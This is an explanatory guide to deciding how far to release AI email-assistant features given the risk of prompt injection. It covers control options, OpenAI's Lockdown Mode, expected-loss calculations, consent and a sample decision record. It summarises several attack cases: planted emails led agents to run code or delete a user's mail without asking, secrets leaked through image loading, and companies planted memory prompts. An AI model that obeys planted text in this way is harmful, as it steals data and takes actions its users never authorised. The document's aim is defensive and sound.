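A feature that can have a serious effect and has no control often just needs one added. For example, if an agent reads and pays invoices, an accountant can approve each payment and the agent will still save hours of typing. But a feature meant to answer clients while the user is asleep can't do that if the user has to approve each answer.

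Before anyone discusses controls, the team should write down the feature's purpose as a result the user wants, such as "clients get an answer within an hour, day or night". Otherwise, the team can reword the purpose to justify whatever decision it prefers. If it defines the purpose as "to act autonomously", it can claim that every approval step defeats that purpose, and if it chooses "to help with email", it can claim that no control does.

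A warning counts as a control only if it arrives before the harm. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes how Salt Labs tested Manus, an agent that users can connect to Gmail. Manus recognised a hidden command in an email and alerted the user. The researchers then disguised a harmless test program in an obscure notation. Manus decoded the program, ran it on a server and warned the user only afterwards. Its developers have since patched the flaw.

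### Six possible decisions

A team that can't release a feature as it is has several options short of withdrawing it. The table lists them in order of severity, each with a simpler version of the feature that uses no language model or takes no action.

| Decision | When it fits | Simpler version to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Release | The worst completed effect is small or easy to reverse | A list of subject lines and opening sentences |
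| Restrict users or data | Serious harm is possible only for certain people or records | Ordinary keyword search for the excluded records |
| Leave off by default | The people who would bear the loss can understand it and decline | The mail program as it was before |
| Remove one capability | One action or exit channel accounts for most of the harm | A draft that the user sends, or plain text without images |
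| Postpone | The team can name a fix and a test that would show it works | Whatever people use for the task today |
| Withdraw | The feature cannot be defended | A fixed rule, such as an out-of-office reply |

The simpler version matters because a feature's benefit is only what it adds beyond the best safe alternative. For example, people may highly value an assistant that answers routine mail until they realize that an out-of-office reply and three templates would handle most of those messages.

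Restricting or removing a feature also has drawbacks. David C recommends the privilege-drop rule, but The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* notes that the post proposing it conceded it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". OpenAI warns that controls which make legitimate work difficult can push users towards less governed alternatives. This is a realistic worry for email. According to a 2026 Menlo report quoted by TechRadar, 36 percent of consumers have given agents access to their email. If an office withdraws its own assistant, staff may connect their mailboxes to someone else's. That risk is a good reason to offer a limited version, but it doesn't make an indefensible one safer.

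A team that postpones a feature needs a condition it can meet for enabling it, such as building software that restricts replies to the original sender. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, reports OpenAI's view that prompt injection may never be fully solved, so waiting for a complete solution could amount to withdrawing the feature.

### OpenAI's Lockdown Mode and "Elevated Risk" labels

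OpenAI leaves many risky functions on and lets users switch them off together with an optional setting, Lockdown Mode. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the setting in February for business, education and healthcare plans. It was meant for a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations. In June, OpenAI began extending it to personal and small business accounts. The table is based on OpenAI's current help page, *Lockdown Mode*.

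| Function | With Lockdown Mode on |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored copies of pages only, which may be out of date |
| Images in answers | ChatGPT may not display them or fetch them from the web; uploading and generating images still work |
| Deep research and agent mode | Off |
| Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing window | Cannot reach the network |
| Downloading files for analysis | Off, but users can still upload files |
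| Connected apps, personal accounts | No live access or changes where these conflict with the mode's protections |
| Connected apps, managed workspaces | The administrator decides |
| Memory, file uploads and sharing a conversation | No change |
| Network access in Codex | No change |

The mode closes exit channels but leaves most entry points open. OpenAI acknowledges that an instruction planted in an uploaded file or a stored web page can still produce a wrong answer. The mode also doesn't guarantee that data can't leave, because apps that remain on, unforeseen combinations of functions and new techniques could all provide a route. OpenAI advises administrators not to let even a trusted app make changes unless they can confirm that an attacker couldn't see the result.

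Users of personal accounts can turn the mode off for a single chat, and an attacker who can distort an answer could use that answer to urge them to do so. An organisation that needs the mode to stay on should prefer the managed version, where an administrator assigns the mode to a role.

Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, welcomed Lockdown Mode because it uses fixed rules to cut off an attacker's means of stealing data. He also inferred that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined attacker.

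OpenAI puts "Elevated Risk" labels on functions in ChatGPT, the Atlas browser and Codex whose risks the industry's safeguards don't yet fully address. In Codex, for example, the label appears beside the setting that gives the agent network access, with an explanation of what changes and when it is appropriate to allow access. According to OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels*, these functions are optional and fall outside the company's standard warranties. OpenAI says it will remove a label once it decides that security advances have reduced the risk enough for general use. It gives no success rate or test for making that decision, so a customer who sees a label disappear should ask what evidence changed.

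### Features other companies withheld, removed or shipped anyway

In August 2025, Anthropic initially limited its Chrome extension, which let Claude click and type in the browser, to 1,000 subscribers because of the risk of prompt injection. *Piloting Claude for Chrome* reports that in 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios, attacks succeeded 23.6 percent of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2 percent with them. In one case, before the safeguards, a planted email about "mailbox hygiene" led Claude to delete the user's mail without asking. Anthropic blocked financial sites, sought testers whose setups were not safety-critical or otherwise sensitive, and said it wanted the success rates "much closer to zero" before a wider release. It also argued that a pilot would reveal attacks that its own tests had missed. Willison (2025) called 11.2 percent "a catastrophic failure rate" and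 doubted that releasing such an agent could be a good idea without complete protection.

The extension is now available on every paid plan. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* reports an attack success rate below 0.08 percent in an internal test that combines techniques known to work. The two figures come from different tests, so comparing them doesn't measure exactly how much the product improved, and Anthropic still warns that "the risk is not zero". The extension is still off by default in organisations that have enabled Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. Other restrictions have loosened, and Claude now asks for permission before visiting financial sites that were once blocked. Anthropic never published the success rate it would consider close enough to zero. A team that postpones a feature should write down its own threshold first, since any improvement can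 look sufficient once people are eager to launch.

Microsoft left Copilot Actions, an agent that operates programs and files on a Windows computer, off by default. It works only after someone turns on a setting for experimental features. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) says the company will use the preview to learn from feedback and add finer controls before making the agent broadly available. Its *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) warns that malicious text in a document or on screen could override the agent's instructions and lead to stolen data or installed malware. Microsoft gives the agent an account separate from the user's so that Windows can restrict the agent without restricting the user.

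GitHub removed one capability from Copilot Chat, its coding assistant, after researchers found an attack. Petri's *GitHub Copilot Chat Hit by ‘CamoLeak’ Flaw Allowing Silent Data Exfiltration* describes how they prepared a separate image address for each character and got the assistant to spell out secrets, such as passwords, by loading the matching images. On 14 August 2025 GitHub stopped Copilot Chat from displaying any images. Programmers lost a minor convenience, and the company no longer had to recognise every possible way of encoding a password in pictures.

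Google shipped its programming tool Antigravity without solving prompt injection. Willison (2025) noted in November that Google's page for bug hunters listed data theft and code execution, both through prompt injection of the tool's browser agent, as "known issues" it was working to fix, so researchers who reported them would earn no reward. Pillar Security found that an attacker could run code even in Antigravity's stricter Secure Mode, because one kind of request never passed through the check, CyberScoop reports. Google patched the flaw in February 2026, nearly eight weeks after hearing of it. A company that responds to a known risk by offering a restricted mode has to test that mode against attacks as thoroughly as the ordinary one, since the people most worried about an attack will rely on it.

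### An expected-loss calculation

A team choosing between these options can estimate what each would cost. If N people use a feature, each meets e hostile texts a year, a text succeeds with probability p, and a success costs c on average, the expected annual loss is:

L = N × e × p × c

All the inputs in this example are invented. Suppose the mail assistant has 100,000 users, who each encounter an average of 0.5 hostile texts a year, for a total of 50,000 exposures. A successful attack on the original version costs $2,000 on average. The redesigned version reduces this to $20, because most successful attacks produce only a misleading summary or a slanted draft. The example uses two success rates. The first, 0.4 percent, is close to the favourable bound for the 720 failed attacks on Claude Code. The second, 10 percent, is the worst result under adaptive attack for a model trained with PIPETTE.

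| Version | Success rate | Successful attacks a year | Loss per success | Annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.4% | 200 | $2,000 | $400,000 |
| Original | 10% | 5,000 | $2,000 | $10,000,000 |
| Redesigned | 0.4% | 200 | $20 | $4,000 |
| Redesigned | 10% | 5,000 | $20 | $100,000 |

Even if attacks on the redesigned version succeed 25 times as often as the team hoped, its losses would be only a quarter of the original version's best-case losses.

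The company has to weigh the loss against the feature's added benefit over a simpler version. In the original version, each user's expected loss is 0.5 × p × $2,000, or $1,000 × p. Suppose users would pay $30 a year more for an assistant that sends replies by itself than for one that only drafts them. Sending is then worth its risk only if p is below 3 percent. The cautious upper bound for those 720 attempts, which treats them as 72 scenarios, was about 4 percent, so even if every attempt in a test of that size failed, the company couldn't tell whether to release the feature.

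In the redesigned version, the expected loss per user is $10 × p a year, so it cannot exceed $10 even if every attack succeeds. If users value the summaries and drafts at $15 more than a mail program without a language model, the company can release them without knowing p. It does need to be sure of the $20 figure, which depends on software limits that a tester can check directly.

### Why the average can mislead

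Attackers influence both e and p, although the formula treats them as properties of the product. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for attacking AI agents this way. If such a tool raised exposures to five per user and the success rate from 0.4 to 10 percent, the original assistant's annual loss would rise from $400,000 to $100 million. A company should therefore recalculate when attackers' behaviour changes, even if its own product hasn't.

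The same average loss can also come from very different risks. If the 50,000 exposures succeed or fail independently, the company can expect between about 170 and 230 successes in 19 years out of 20, and can budget for them. But every user has the same model and the same filter, so a text that works against one may work against all. Suppose attackers have a 0.4 percent chance each year of finding such a text, and no attack succeeds otherwise. The expected loss is still $400,000 a year, but it now comes from a 1 in 250 chance of losing $100 million and possibly the business. The company would learn almost nothing about the size of that risk from a first year without incidents.

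Some harms can't sensibly be given a dollar value. If 199 attacks cost $500 each and one costs $300,500, the average is $2,000. A refund might settle each of the 199, but the last attack might reveal a person's new address to someone they were hiding from. Money can compensate that person but can't make the address secret again. It is better to leave such outcomes out of the calculation and require an independent control for each, whatever the expected loss.

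Finally, a company may count only the losses it hears about. If $1,500 of every $2,000 in losses falls on the user's clients and colleagues, who get nothing from the feature, a company that counts only its customers' complaints will record $100,000 a year instead of $400,000.

### Tolerances or guarantees

In September 2025, *The Economist* proposed that builders of AI systems should think like Victorian engineers, who made bridges stronger than necessary because they couldn't trust the quality of their iron. It argued that AI developers should build in redundancy instead of hoping that more training data will cure every fault. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, agrees with most of this but not with applying it to security, where he considers 99 percent protection a failure. Unlike flaws in iron, attackers search for a system's weakest point and can exploit it repeatedly.

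This objection applies most strongly to redundant filters. Two filters that each miss one attack in 100 would together miss one in 10,000 if their mistakes were unrelated. But an attacker who knows about both will write a text that passes both. Engineers' tolerances make much more sense when applied to the damage an attack can do. A spending cap, or a rule that replies go only to the original sender, provides a margin that doesn't shrink as the attacker gets cleverer.

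The other defence of release is that adults may choose their own risks. In its announcement of the labels, OpenAI says some users may be comfortable with the risk and should be able to decide for themselves. The benefit to them can be large. Willison himself has described getting "enormous value" from running coding agents with as few restrictions as possible, while worrying deeply about the danger. He advises giving such agents only credentials for test accounts with strict spending limits. A programmer who does this has made an informed choice and limited the possible damage.

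Releasing the feature first and learning from incidents is risky, as David C's account of SQL injection illustrates. Attacks peaked around 2010, when databases were already central to many websites but few of those sites had protected themselves. It took a decade of breaches for safer defaults to become normal, even though developers could use parameterised queries, a defence that has no equivalent for prompt injection.

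Tolerances and user choice can justify releasing a feature when the people at risk could withstand the worst action it can complete. They are good arguments for releasing the redesigned assistant's summaries, which may occasionally be wrong. When the worst effect is serious and irreversible, Willison's position is stronger, because an attacker can keep trying and a low success rate may only delay a successful attack.

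### Whether the user can consent for everyone in the inbox

Consent can justify a risk only if the person giving it understood the risk, could have refused, and is the one who would bear the loss. Existing products often don't meet these conditions even for their own users.

Antigravity asks users to confirm that they trust a project's files, and warns that the agent may take unsafe actions that lose or leak data. Mindgard, a security company, objects that users must agree before they can use any of the tool's core functions. People who decline a similar request in the code editor VS Code can still do most of their work. This difference matters when a company treats the user's answer as a defence. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* describes an attack that Copilot Chat's vendor declined to fix because, it said, VS Code's trust setting should cover it. But a programmer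 who trusts a project enough to open it has not clearly agreed to let the assistant follow instructions hidden in its filenames.

On a shared Windows computer, only an administrator can turn on Microsoft's experimental setting, but this enables it for every user. In newer preview builds, an agent also needs a user's permission by default before opening that user's files.

An assistant's user can accept the risk to their own bank statement, but they have no authority to accept it for other people whose information is in the mailbox. That information may include a client's contract, a colleague's medical news and an applicant's passport. Nobody asks these people whether they accept the risk, and the applicant doesn't know the assistant exists and can't turn it off. In an office, many of the files also belong to the employer.

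On its safety page, Anthropic advises against using Claude in Chrome on sites that contain other people's personal information, and says the user remains responsible for everything Claude does there. Taken literally, the advice rules out almost any webmail page. Making the user responsible determines who is to blame, but it would not stop a stranger from getting the applicant's passport.

People who send email already accept roughly the ordinary risks of email. The recipient may forward a message, let an assistant read it, store it with a company that scans it for spam, or get hacked. Nobody thinks recipients need every correspondent's permission to buy a new laptop. An agent that can open the entire mailbox and send files anywhere creates a new and larger risk, because any stranger with the address can try to get those files.

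The company has to protect correspondents by limiting what the assistant can do with their messages. A notice at the foot of the user's emails wouldn't be enough, because people read it after they have written, and someone applying for a job or a mortgage can't easily refuse to write. In the redesigned version, a planted email can't be used to access other people's mail, so the user has to consent to little more than their own risk of being misled. Where that isn't enough, an administrator can exclude folders that hold health or personnel records.

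### The mail assistant, function by function

**The redesigned inbox summariser should be released.** A planted email can distort only its own summary. The version without a language model, which shows each message's subject and opening lines, is safer but much less useful for long messages. The main danger is that people will act on a summary without checking it, so release depends on the feature showing the original text of emails about payments.

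**Web search should be off by default.** The search runs in a session without mail or notes, so the worst a page can do is mislead the user. But queries go to an outside company, and some offices will not want to send it their clients' names, so each office's administrator should decide whether to turn search on. Users lose little while it is off, because an ordinary browser does nearly the same job.

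**Automatic saving of preferences should be removed.** A settings page where users type their own preferences provides most of the benefit and needs no language model. Companies, as well as thieves, try to exploit automatic saving. Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Thwarts AI Prompt Injection Attacks Aimed To Manipulate AI Engines* (2026) reports that Microsoft found more than 50 different prompts, from 31 companies in 14 industries, that tried to make AI assistants remember the company as a trusted source. The companies hid the prompts behind buttons offering to summarise a page, and clicking one opened the assistant with the prompt already filled in as a request. The mail assistant must therefore refuse links that fill in a request or a preference, because it treats text in either field as the user's own words.

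**The assistant should draft replies but not send them unattended.** Unattended sending is meant to give clients an answer while the user is away. Software could restrict each reply to the original sender and let it draw only on messages that person has already seen, which would stop the theft of contracts. But a planted email could still make the assistant accept a price or promise a delivery date in the user's name. Only approval by a person would prevent that, and requiring approval would defeat the purpose of unattended sending, so the function meets all the conditions for a feature that cannot be defended. An out-of-office reply can tell clients when to expect an answer without committing the user to anything. Drafts keep much of the remaining value, and the user reads them before sending.

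A limited form of automatic reply might be defensible later. The user could write five short, harmless replies, such as one confirming receipt, and a model could pick which to send. An attacker could at most make the model send the wrong one. The present design forbids a model that reads outside text from triggering an action, so allowing this would need a separate decision.

### The decision record

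The decision is easy to forget when the team changes, so somebody should write it down in a form a newcomer could act on. OpenAI advises companies to name an accountable owner for each agent and to document who responds to an incident, how to stop unsafe work and what must happen before it resumes.

| Item | Record for the mail assistant |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Users deal with routine mail faster, and send every message themselves |
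| Decision | Release summaries and drafts; leave web search off by default; remove automatic memory; withdraw unattended sending |
| Owner | The director responsible for the mail product, who can switch it off without asking the team that built it |
| Worst completed effect | A user reads a false summary or an answer based on a misleading web page |
| Accepted residual risk | Up to 2 percent of attacks like those tested may cause harm; a user may act on a false summary or send a slanted draft |
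| Risk not accepted | Any message, file or note that leaves or changes without the user's action |
| People who didn't choose the feature | Correspondents; no model reads their mail together with a stranger's unless that stranger was already part of the conversation |
| Shut-off | A separate switch for each function, and one that also cancels the assistant's access to every mailbox |
| Before restarting | The owner has seen the cause, the repair and a repeat of the failed test |
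| Next review | In six months, or sooner if a listed change occurs |

The shut-off has two parts because ending a task may leave a valid access token with another service, and cancelling a token doesn't stop work already in progress, according to OpenAI's guide. The team should practise using both parts on a test mailbox and confirm that the assistant can no longer open a message. Separate switches let a company stop one function and keep the rest. Meta did this with its Muse agent in response to a flaw unrelated to prompt injection. After researchers found that they could look up about 6,800 shared conversations, Meta paused the sharing links and left the agent running while it reviewed the report, according to Engadget's *Meta suspends Muse chats sharing feature after it left private details exposed*.

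The following changes reopen the decision:

- a new tool, or a new function in an existing one
- a new source of data, such as attachments or a shared drive
- a new model, system prompt or filter
- a new group of users, particularly one that handles health, legal or financial records
- any way for a model's output to take effect without the user
- a successful attack, a near miss, or a marked rise in planted text reaching users.

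Suppose that, four months after release, a salesperson asks for drafts that can quote current prices from the company's shared drive. The drafting model would then read a stranger's email together with internal files, and a request planted in the email could put a confidential discount into the reply. The user would still approve every message, but if a hurried user sent that draft, the result would be worse than the worst completed effect listed in the record. The connection to the drive therefore stays off until the owner has seen a new test and signed a new record. The team might instead propose using a public price list, which contains only information the stranger is allowed to know.
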